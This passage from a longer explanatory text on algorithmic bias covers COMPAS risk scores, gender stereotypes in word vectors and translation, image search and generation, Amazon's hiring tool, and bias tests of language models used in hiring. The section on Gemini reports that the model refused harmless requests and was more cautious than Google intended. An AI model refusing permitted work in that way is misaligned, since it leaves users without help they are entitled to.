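|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

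The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had counted those correctly. The false negative rates barely change because the 998 extra people had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders.

ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but its rejoinder was wrong to say that COMPAS flagged fewer white defendants than actually reoffended. On the corrected figures, the tool flagged about 32 per cent of white defendants and 30 per cent reoffended, so it slightly overestimated their risk. It overestimated the risk of Black defendants by much more, flagging about 57 per cent when 43 per cent reoffended. The corrections also slightly weaken Northpointe's case, because the difference in PPV grows from about four percentage points to six. Nearly half of all defendants with medium or high scores did not reoffend within two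 years, so a flag was a weaker predictor of reoffending than either side had thought.

### Guessing at a secret formula

Barenstein could find this mistake because ProPublica had published its data and code. Northpointe published neither for COMPAS, so Rudin and colleagues had to work out what they could from the scores.

Researchers tested an equation in the COMPAS user guide that subtracts a fixed amount from the raw score for every year of a defendant's age. People with no criminal record who have just been arrested for the first time should get the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide was right, plotting the lowest score at each age should produce a straight line. Instead, the line bent, with the general score falling by about 0.056 for each year up to 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that.

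The estimated effect of race depends on how well a study adjusts for age. If Black defendants tend to be younger, a crude adjustment leaves some of the effect of youth in the estimate for race. Rudin and colleagues said that ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship between age and the score. Its published model actually sorted people into three age bands, which is still crude because it treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect, which only Northpointe could confirm, Rudin and colleagues found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. This finding casts serious doubt on the claim that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score, but it does not affect the error rates.

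The company replied that the guide gave an informal description for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answered "It is an equation!" and took the reply as a sign that the program may indeed transform age in a way the guide did not mention.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether the cause was a data entry error or the formula itself. James Rivelli scored 3 out of 10 despite convictions that included aggravated assault. He told ProPublica he was surprised the score was so low, since he had spent five years in a Massachusetts prison. Northpointe said that every agency using its tools had full access to the variables and scoring. Defendants, who have the strongest reason to look for mistakes, did not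 have the same access.

A simpler tool would be easier to check. Several studies, some using the Broward data, had found that models based on little more than age and past crimes were as accurate as complicated ones. One such model predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin and colleagues did not recommend using it, but a defendant can apply it without a computer, and anyone can see that it treats 19-year-old men and women differently and object. Such a model may well have the same racial gap in its errors as COMPAS, so being easy to inspect does not necessarily make it fairer.

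### A comparison with untrained people

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published a study in *Science Advances* that compared COMPAS with people who had no criminal justice training. Zoukis reported in *Risk Assessment Software* that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than they did. A formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

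Equivant raised three objections in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, including that the risk score used six inputs, not 137, because most of the questions measured a defendant's needs. This correction is fair, though the company presumably counted a group of related questions as one input. Rudin and colleagues counted up to 26 questions that feed into the violence score.

The company also suspected that the researchers had built and tested their two-input formula on the same people, which can make a formula look more accurate than it is. This is a real risk for models with many inputs, but a formula with only two can fit little of the random variation in a large sample.

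Finally, the reply cited the "virtually equal predictive accuracy" as support for COMPAS, saying the tool met a common standard for risk assessments. COMPAS may have met that standard, but few critics had said that it predicted nothing. The reply did not answer the harder question of why a court should use a secret formula if a public one with two inputs worked as well.

### The Loomis warnings

The most important legal challenge came from Wisconsin, where the state charged Eric Loomis with driving a stolen vehicle and fleeing the police. In 2013 a judge sentenced him to eight and a half years and mentioned that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk. Loomis argued that using a secret score at sentencing violated his right to due process.

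The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required a written warning in every presentence report with a COMPAS score. The warning states that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and can't identify a particular person as high risk, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as risky. It also states that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

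The warnings are accurate, but it is unclear how a judge should use them. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, quoted in a 2020 article by Rudin and colleagues, pointed out that judges are free to discount the score but understand its calculation no better than the defence does. For example, a judge who knows that Loomis has joined a treatment programme can't tell how much that should offset his score without knowing what went into it. Neither the ruling nor the company's response to ProPublica changed how the software calculates a score.

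Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the company behind COMPAS was trying to make its secret model public under a patent, which they called "a big change". A patent would let outsiders read the method while the company kept control of its use.

COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) examines four years of its predictions at a jail in New Mexico, where administrators can use risk scores to assign housing, programmes and security staff. The report attributes the jail's previous validation, from 2020, to Jackson and Mendoza, apparently the same two researchers who answered Rudin and colleagues on the company's behalf. New York State began piloting COMPAS for people on probation in 2001 and had extended it to every county outside New York City by 2010, but did not publish its first full evaluation until 2012. That study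 covered more than 16,000 people and did not compare results by race.

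## 2016–2018: gender stereotypes in word vectors, translation and image search

COMPAS scored individual defendants, so its critics could check each score against what the person later did. In 2016, computer scientists reported stereotypes in word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software used to represent words. Engineers were building these vectors into search engines and programs that read CVs, although the vectors made no decisions themselves. Researchers proposed a way to remove the stereotypes, and later studies tested how much remained. Google's translation and image products showed similar stereotypes directly to users.

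### Words as lists of numbers

A word vector, also called a word embedding, is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word. A learning procedure produces these vectors from a huge collection of text. GloVe, a popular program from Stanford University, counts how often words occur within about ten words of each other, and adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Nurse" and "doctor" both tend to appear near "patient" and "hospital", so their vectors end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

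The differences between vectors also carry information. If you take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", the result is close to "queen". The same arithmetic can solve the puzzle "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?"

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried analogy puzzles on a widely used set of word vectors that the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. When they asked for the word that is to "woman" as "computer programmer" is to "man", the answer was "homemaker". They thought one might expect little gender bias in these articles because they were written largely by professional journalists.

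To measure the problem more systematically, the researchers generated 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. At least half the workers called 29 of the pairs (19 per cent) stereotypes, such as sewing/carpentry and nurse/surgeon, and 72 appropriate, such as queen/king.

The vectors captured some stereotypes that simple word counts would have missed. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers tend to mention a nurse's gender only when it is unexpected. The vectors still placed "nurse" closer to "female", because they also reflect the other words that "nurse" appears with.

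Bolukbasi and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of how this could affect people. Carnegie Mellon University's directory had 127 pages for computer science students that differed only in the students' names. If a search engine used the vectors to rank these pages, it could put a student named John above one named Mary, because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names. They did not show that any search engine had done this.

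### Associations that match human ones

A second group, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, compared word vectors with people in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, April 2017). They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Most people, for example, pair flowers more quickly with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and insects more quickly with unpleasant words.

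The researchers used the closeness of word vectors in place of reaction times. They calculated each word's average closeness to one set of words, such as "he" and "brother", and subtracted its average closeness to another, such as "she" and "sister". They then averaged these scores for two groups of words, such as mathematical and artistic terms, and divided the difference between the averages by the standard deviation to get an effect size. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The vectors came from GloVe, trained on about 840 billion words of web text.

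| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| White-associated names pleasant, Black-associated names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

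The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one describes variation among people and the other variation among words, so the table can't show that the software was more sexist than the public. But Caliskan and colleagues found every human association they looked for, and found nearly all of them again in the Google News vectors, although the racial association was much weaker there (0.58).

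They also found that, across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female terms had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. Part of what looks like prejudice in the vectors is therefore an accurate description of who does which job. It can still lead to unfair treatment, since a particular man may be a good nurse even though most nurses are women.

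Researchers disagreed about whether to remove bias from word vectors. Narayanan wrote in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a 2016 Princeton CITP blog post on a draft of the study, that "bias is meaning" and that removing it "necessarily harms meaning". He preferred to leave the vectors alone and control how a program acts on them, much as people can learn not to act on their prejudices. Hal Daumé III objected in a comment that "male" may correlate with "doctor" but is not part of what the word means. In the draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan wrote that it was impossible to eliminate such prejudice entirely and that systems would have to compensate for it. The published version dropped "necessarily" from the title.

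Bolukbasi and colleagues recognised that some applications might benefit from knowing which jobs are mostly male. They still recommended erring on the side of neutrality, because software could amplify the stereotypes it had learned.

### Removing the gender direction

Their repair, which they called hard debiasing, has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. The method takes ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and calculates the difference within each pair. These differences are not quite parallel, partly because words have other uses (as in "oh man!"), so the method finds the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among them.
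2. Neutralise words that are not gendered by definition. If *w* is the word's vector and *g* is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, the method calculates *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*, which removes the gender component. It then stretches the result back to length 1.
3. Equalise pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that they differ only in gender and are equally close to every neutral word.

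Suppose each word vector has only two numbers. The first measures gender, with female positive and male negative, and the second measures how closely the word is associated with looking after people. "Babysit" is (0.28, 0.96), "grandmother" is (0.60, 0.80) and "grandfather" is (−0.80, 0.60). All three vectors have length 1, so we can find the closeness of two words by multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers and adding the two products.

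Neutralising "babysit" sets its first number, 0.28, to zero and rescales the vector to length 1, giving (0, 1). The word is still closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because "grandmother" has a higher second number. Equalising replaces the pair's second numbers with their average, 0.70, and sets their first numbers to 0.71 and −0.71. The two vectors are then equally far from neutral, on opposite sides, and still have length 1.

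| | "Babysit" and "grandmother" | "Babysit" and "grandfather" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| After neutralising | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After equalising | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Someone has to decide which words to neutralise. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions and their own judgement to choose 218 gendered words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the full set. "Rabbi" and "beard" were among the hard cases. Equalising can also remove useful distinctions, such as the use of "grandfather", but not "grandmother", as a verb meaning to exempt an old building from new regulations.

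The method worked well in the researchers' own tests. The share of generated pairs that crowd workers called stereotypes fell from 19 to 6 per cent. The original vectors completed the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the new ones completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed, which is some evidence against Narayanan's concern that debiasing would harm meaning.

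### What the repair left behind

Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that these methods mostly hid the bias. After the repair, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The repair removes the same small component from each of these words' vectors, so most of their similarity remains. The old groupings can remain in the other 299 dimensions of a real vector, whereas in the two-dimensional example every neutral word ends up at the same point.

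Gonen and Goldberg tested this in two main ways. First, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used a program to sort the repaired vectors for those words into two clusters without any information about gender. Second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in either test.

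They also tested a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains vectors from scratch. It concentrates information about gender in one number of each vector, so that users can drop that number.

| | Clusters that match gender | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Google News vectors, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Google News vectors, after hard debiasing | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| GloVe vectors, ordinary training | 100% | 98.65% |
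| GloVe vectors, gender number dropped | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Deleting the gender direction leaves "receptionist" as a proxy for gender, just as deleting the gender column left netball as one in the invented hiring data. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a program trained on biased hiring records could still learn to favour men based on stereotypical words in their CVs. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool showed that gendered words in job applications were also a problem in practice.

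Their tests used the most biased words, so the results would probably be less striking for an average word. The tests also measured whether a program could recover the stereotypes, not how much harm a particular product would do with them. Still, the results are strong evidence against treating the repaired vectors as gender-neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed this kind of indirect bias when they found that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They reported that the repair moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations closest to "softball". The new tests provided a way to measure the repair's overall effect, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had said was difficult.

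### Was the famous analogy real?

The example in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper was weaker evidence than it looked. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard software for solving analogies never returns a word from the question. When completing "man is to doctor as woman is to...", it could not return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer.

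Suppose the word vectors, not scaled to length 1, are (3, 1) for "man", (4, 1) for "woman", (3, 9) for "doctor" and (6, 8) for "nurse". To answer "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the software subtracts "man" from "doctor" and adds "woman", which gives (4, 9). The nearest word is "doctor", at a distance of 1, while "nurse" is 2.2 away. If the software excludes "doctor" because it was in the question, the answer becomes "nurse".

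When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction from the standard method, its answers changed.

| Question | Words in the question barred | Any word allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

The restriction has an innocent purpose, which is to stop the software from repeating a word from the question. Without it, accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies fell from 74 to 21 per cent, mostly because of such repetition. Even the famous king and queen example became "man is to king as woman is to king". Bolukbasi and colleagues had mentioned the restriction in an appendix, but most people who repeated their headline probably didn't know about it.

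They had also generated their 150 pairs with a different formula, which looks for two words whose difference is parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". It still returned "nurse" for the he/she question after Nissim and colleagues loosened the restrictions. But this formula effectively rules out identical words too, and its results depend on settings that have no obviously correct value. For the man/woman question, changing the vocabulary size and the permitted distance between the words could produce "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist".

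Researchers can also find bias because they expect it. Manzini and colleagues reported in 2019 that the vectors completed "black is to criminal as caucasian is to" with "police". They had accidentally reversed the question, so the vectors had actually paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". They later corrected the mistake.

Nissim and colleagues said explicitly that the vectors did contain stereotypes. The association tests in *Science* and the clusters in *Lipstick on a Pig* are much better evidence of this than the programmer and homemaker example, because they didn't rely on solving analogies.

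### "He is a doctor, she is a nurse"

Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire" into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", and did the same with equivalent sentences in Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian.

Google Translate had learned from hundreds of millions of existing translations and gave only one answer to each query. Such a system can exaggerate patterns in its training data. If 70 per cent of the doctors in those translations are "he" and 30 per cent are "she", a system that always chooses the more likely pronoun will use "he" for every doctor whose gender is not specified in the original text.

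Prates, Avelar and Lamb tested job titles in twelve gender-neutral languages and found "a strong tendency towards male defaults", as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts. The tendency was particularly strong for jobs in science and technology.

In December 2018 Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine translations for some queries. Users who typed "o bir doktor" saw both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor", as Kuczmarski (2018) announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*. It also began giving masculine and feminine forms for single English words, such as "surgeon", in French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

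Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, explained that the Turkish version first used a classifier to detect sentences that left a person's gender open. Google estimated that about 10 per cent of Turkish queries did so. For those sentences, the translation model produced a masculine version, a feminine version and an ordinary one. Engineers had retrained the model to respond to a marker that specified the gender.

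After a final check, users saw both gendered versions only if the two were identical apart from gender. If one had "really" where the other had "actually", the user got the single default translation, including any stereotype it contained. Because the check was so strict, the feature appeared for only about 60 per cent of the sentences that should have triggered it.

Google replaced this design in April 2020. The new system first translates the sentence, then checks whether the translation specifies a gender that the original does not. If so, a second model rewrites the translation with the other gender, which avoids most accidental differences in wording between the two versions. Johnson (2020) reported in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that the reduction in bias for Turkish rose from 60 to 95 per cent. Google also introduced the feature for Finnish, Hungarian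 and Persian, with reductions of at least 90 per cent.

"Bias" here means choosing a gender that the original leaves open. If the old system did this for 90 per cent of ambiguous sentences, a 95 per cent reduction would leave 4.5 per cent. The figures are Google's own, and Google counts a sentence as fixed if the user sees both versions, even if the model's first guess is as stereotyped as before. In that respect the redesign resembles the blocked "gorilla" label in Google Photos, but it is a much better fix for users, who get an extra translation instead of losing a search result. It is also close to what Narayanan had recommended for word vectors.

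### Translation since the redesign

Showing two versions helps only in the languages and sentence types that the feature covers. AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* criticised Google's translations between European languages that have separate masculine and feminine words for many jobs. Google explained that it often lacked enough direct translations between two languages, so it translated through English. The German *Historikerin*, a female historian, becomes "historian" in English, and Google then has to guess her gender when translating into the target language. This is worse than the Turkish problem in one way, because the original sentence stated the gender and the system lost it.

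Recent tests still show a strong bias towards masculine forms. *Translate With Care* (2025) included sentences in which using "he" or "she" would imply a stereotype, for example about intelligence, wealth or leadership. Google Translate used "he" in 75 per cent of them and "she" in 19 per cent. For leadership and traditionally masculine subjects, it used male pronouns five to six times as often as female ones. OpenAI's GPT-4, since replaced by newer models, had a similar bias and used gender-neutral pronouns in only 2.5 per cent of these sentences. Models that the researchers trained further on their own examples were much less biased.

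An automated test may record only one translation per sentence, so these figures may not reflect what people see on Google's website. But they suggest that the default translation is still skewed in products that show only one.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) compared translators built on large language models with an older design and found that the newer ones were not generally better at handling gender. It measured two possible causes separately, a model's default assumption about gender and its use of clues in the sentence. Training after the main run, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, improved its use of context and reduced its masculine default.

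*ConGA* (2026) found the same default in translations from English to Italian, and *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found it for occupations in translations from Basque. According to *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, ChatGPT offers alternative genders more often than Google Translate does, but its main answers tend toward masculine forms in a similar way. Google's practice of showing both forms therefore still seems useful, even with better models.

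### Pictures of chief executives

A page of image search results can show many people, so the dispute is about what mixture it should show. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared Google's pictures of people in various occupations with American employment statistics. Women made up 11 per cent of the people pictured for "CEO", but 27 per cent of chief executives in the United States.

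Some people would want the results to match the workforce, and others would want equal numbers of men and women so that the pictures don't discourage girls from becoming executives. Google's results fell short of both standards. The study also found that changing the mix of men and women in the pictures could slightly shift people's estimates of how many women worked in an occupation, so the results could help spread a false impression.

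Later searches for "CEO" showed more women. But when Feng and Shah tested Google and three other search engines in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), they found that small changes in wording could bring back the old pattern. A search for "CEO United States", for example, returned fewer women than a search for "CEO" alone.

We would expect this if Google had corrected the results for well-known queries and left its general ranking system unchanged. It doesn't prove that Google did so, because adding a country also changes which web pages match the search. Either way, somebody who repeated only the 2015 search would have overestimated the improvement. A fair test has to include wordings that the company is unlikely to have prepared for.

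### Gemini's overcorrection

An image generator makes new pictures, but it learns from existing ones and can reproduce their stereotypes. When Bloomberg reporters tested Stable Diffusion in 2023, women appeared in about 3 per cent of its pictures of judges, although about a third of American judges were women. Google tried to avoid this kind of result when its Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people in February 2024, but it made a different mistake.

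Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused some requests to show white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the product "woke". Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google paused the feature on 22 February, about three weeks after launch.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since users around the world who ask for football players probably want more than one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.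 Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

The post didn't explain how the tuning worked, but a hypothetical rule shows how the first error could happen. If a program added "of various ethnicities" to every request for a picture of people, the phrase would suit "someone walking a dog", which leaves ethnicity open, but not "a German soldier in 1943", where the historical setting rules out most of the variety.

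Google Translate had dealt with a similar problem in 2018 by first checking whether a Turkish sentence specified the person's gender. Gemini needed an equivalent check for ethnicity, which is harder to build because a request for an image of a Viking implies an ethnicity without mentioning it.

The false pictures were a good argument against applying the same correction to every request, but a poor one against trying to correct stereotypes, because an uncorrected generator also produces false pictures, such as a judiciary that is almost entirely male. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, and Google began letting paying subscribers generate pictures of people again in August 2024. Such testing needs to cover both open requests, such as "a judge", and requests that specify a group or period, because a change that improves the results for the first kind can make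 those for the second worse.

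## 2018: Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

Skewed translations and image results mostly harm people by misrepresenting them. In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built an experimental program that learned similar associations from CVs and scored women lower for technical jobs. Amazon had already ended the project, and almost everything publicly known about it comes from five people Reuters did not name.

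### What the five people said

Amazon began work on the tool in 2014, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wanted software that could search the web for candidates worth recruiting. The program gave each candidate one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One source said people at the company hoped to feed it 100 CVs, get back the top five and hire them.

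The team built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location. It trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as writing various kinds of code. One source said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They also lowered the scores of CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name.

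By 2015 Amazon had realised that the program was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but the sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Reuters reported that Amazon's tool was biased against women and also often recommended unqualified people. Reuters' sources said that the results were coming back almost at random when Amazon shut the project down, though people often give sexism as the only reason. Amazon might have found it harder to give up a tool that favoured men but reliably found excellent engineers.

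It is also unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", and declined to discuss its technical problems. It did not dispute that recruiters had seen the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if Amazon meant a formal evaluation, but the scores would still have had some influence if recruiters read the five-star CVs first.

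Amazon has not published the code, training data or test results. Unlike in the St George's case, nobody outside the company knows how many points applicants lost for a particular word. The report is credible, partly because Amazon did not deny the bias, but it is still a single news story.

### Why editing out "women's" was not enough

Dastin attributed the bias to the large majority of men among past applicants. That could fully explain it if the models looked for CVs that resembled the old ones, since few of those would have contained "women's". It would not fully explain it if the models compared people Amazon had hired with people it had rejected. If Amazon had hired 20 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, the word would not have predicted rejection, however few women applied. For models of this second kind to learn the bias, Amazon's past hiring decisions must have been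 skewed as well. The Reuters story does not make clear which kind Amazon built.

An invented example of the second kind shows why the edits could fail. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied to a firm, and the managers hired 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women, ignoring the wording of their CVs. Every applicant described a recent project with either "executed" or "coordinated", and 50 of the women also mentioned a women's club or college. A model given only these words can at best predict the past hiring rate for each combination of them.

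| Words on the CV | Men | Women | Hired | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women's", with either verb | 0 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| "Executed", without "women's" | 600 | 30 | 183 | 29% |
| "Coordinated", without "women's" | 200 | 120 | 72 | 22.5% |

The engineers then remove "women's" and train the model again.

| Words on the CV | Men | Women | Hired | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
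| "Executed" | 600 | 40 | 184 | 29% |
| "Coordinated" | 200 | 160 | 76 | 21% |

Suppose the next 1,000 applicants have the same mix of words, and the firm rejects anyone whose predicted chance is below 25 per cent. The original model would let through 75 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women, while the edited one would let through the same share of men and 20 per cent of the women. The edit helps only the ten women who wrote both "women's" and "executed". It also slightly lowers the prediction for "coordinated", because that verb now provides some of the information that "women's" used to.

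The edited model favors men even more than the managers did. They hired men at three times the rate of women, while the model passes men at 3.75 times the rate. The gap is wider because the cut-off turns a modest difference in predicted chances into acceptance for résumés with one verb and rejection for those with the other.

The firm could neutralise the two verbs as well. But with 500 models and about 50,000 terms, Amazon had up to 25 million combinations of model and term to check, not counting words that reveal gender only together. Newer software can pick up such clues too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which also reviews research on hiring, cites a test of nine language models in which the ordinary prose of CVs still revealed applicants' demographic identity after researchers removed identifying details. Counting how many men and women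 pass is therefore a better check than searching for suspicious words.

### What the withdrawal achieved

Amazon deserves some credit because its own staff apparently found the fault within about a year, and the company did not sell the tool or let it choose employees unaided. Rachel Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), thought it fortunate that Amazon had stopped. But in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), published two days after the Reuters story, she warned that hundreds of companies were using tools that were probably just as flawed.

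Goodman argued that all such tools look for applicants who resemble people someone has already judged desirable, usually current employees, and so are "merely laundering" human bias through software. She listed details that could act as proxies for race, including an applicant's postcode, languages and membership of a Black student union, as well as speech patterns and eye contact in video interviews.

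The word "all" is too broad, since a program can compare an applicant's skills with those in the job posting without learning from current staff. But a firm that wanted to predict good performance would have a similar problem if it measured performance by managers' ratings.

Ending the project protected people who might have applied to Amazon, but did little for applicants elsewhere. Amazon did not publish its findings, so the public learned of the problem about three years later, through leaks. By then HireVue was analysing speech and facial expressions in video interviews for employers, and LinkedIn was ranking candidates for job postings. An account of which terms Amazon's models penalised, and how its engineers tested the edits, would have helped other companies check their own tools. Amazon kept a much reduced version of its program, which it used to remove duplicate profiles. One of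 Dastin's sources said a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

Goodman wanted regulators to examine applicant pools and hiring results as well as the software. Rejected applicants could hardly do this themselves, because people who never get an interview usually can't tell what ruled them out. A federal law could also make it a crime for outside researchers to test employment websites for discrimination, and the ACLU was challenging that law in court.

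### Language models that screen applications

An employer can now automate screening without a team like Amazon's in Edinburgh, by giving CVs to a language model such as ChatGPT and asking for a score or a ranking. Outsiders can also test these models by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the answers, a method that labour economists developed to study human employers.

Several early tests found that language models favoured white names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a test with more than 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded white and female. In another test, with 42 prompt templates, models gave less favourable advice about people with names associated with women or racial minorities, and the least favourable advice when the names were associated with Black women.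 A third test found that hiring emails favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, but the pattern changed with the prompt's wording.

More recent models often show the opposite bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias and 13 for gender bias, using over 24,000 paired job postings per model. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Models released from 2024 onwards either showed no gender gap or favoured women. On race, they either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points. The paper describes this as a reversal of the earlier bias towards white applicants, and describes bias in either direction as unfair.

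A gap of 3.01 points means about 30 extra favourable decisions for Black applicants in every 1,000 pairs. If a model advanced 50 per cent of white applicants and 53 per cent of Black ones, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.94, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With 24,000 pairs, researchers can detect gaps that would matter little to one employer but could affect thousands of people if many employers used the same model.

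Other researchers found no consistent direction of bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to identical CVs without them. One version of Claude rated a well-qualified human-resources CV higher when it had a name, whether male or female, while a version of DeepSeek did so only for female names. A version of Gemini marked down an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job when the CV had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white person. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also describes work by Vohra and Ravikiran, who planned 36 comparisons in advance across hiring, lending and medical triage. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, 36 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about two false alarms (36 × 0.05 = 1.8) even if names made no difference.

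Part of the disagreement comes from testing different models. Developers may have trained the newer ones to avoid discriminating against minorities, and some may have overcorrected, but these experiments can't show whether either happened. The form of the question matters too. Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did. Suppose a model's underlying score for a CV is 8.1 out of 10 with one name and 8.0 with another. The model would give both an 8 if asked for whole-number ratings, but it might pick the first name nearly every time if asked which applicant is better.

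The choice of names can also affect the result, because a name may suggest age or social class as well as race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gave men and women in each racial group the same surnames. It uses the group labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not for anyone's identity.

A model could score perfectly on these tests and still have the fault reported at Amazon. If only the name changes, both versions of a CV mention the same women's chess club and use the same verbs, so a model that penalises those words will penalise both equally. The tests also used general-purpose models, and an employer's own instructions could produce different results.

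### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in February 2023, is one of the first to challenge such screening in court. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, which includes tools for handling job applications. No court has yet decided whether those tools discriminate.

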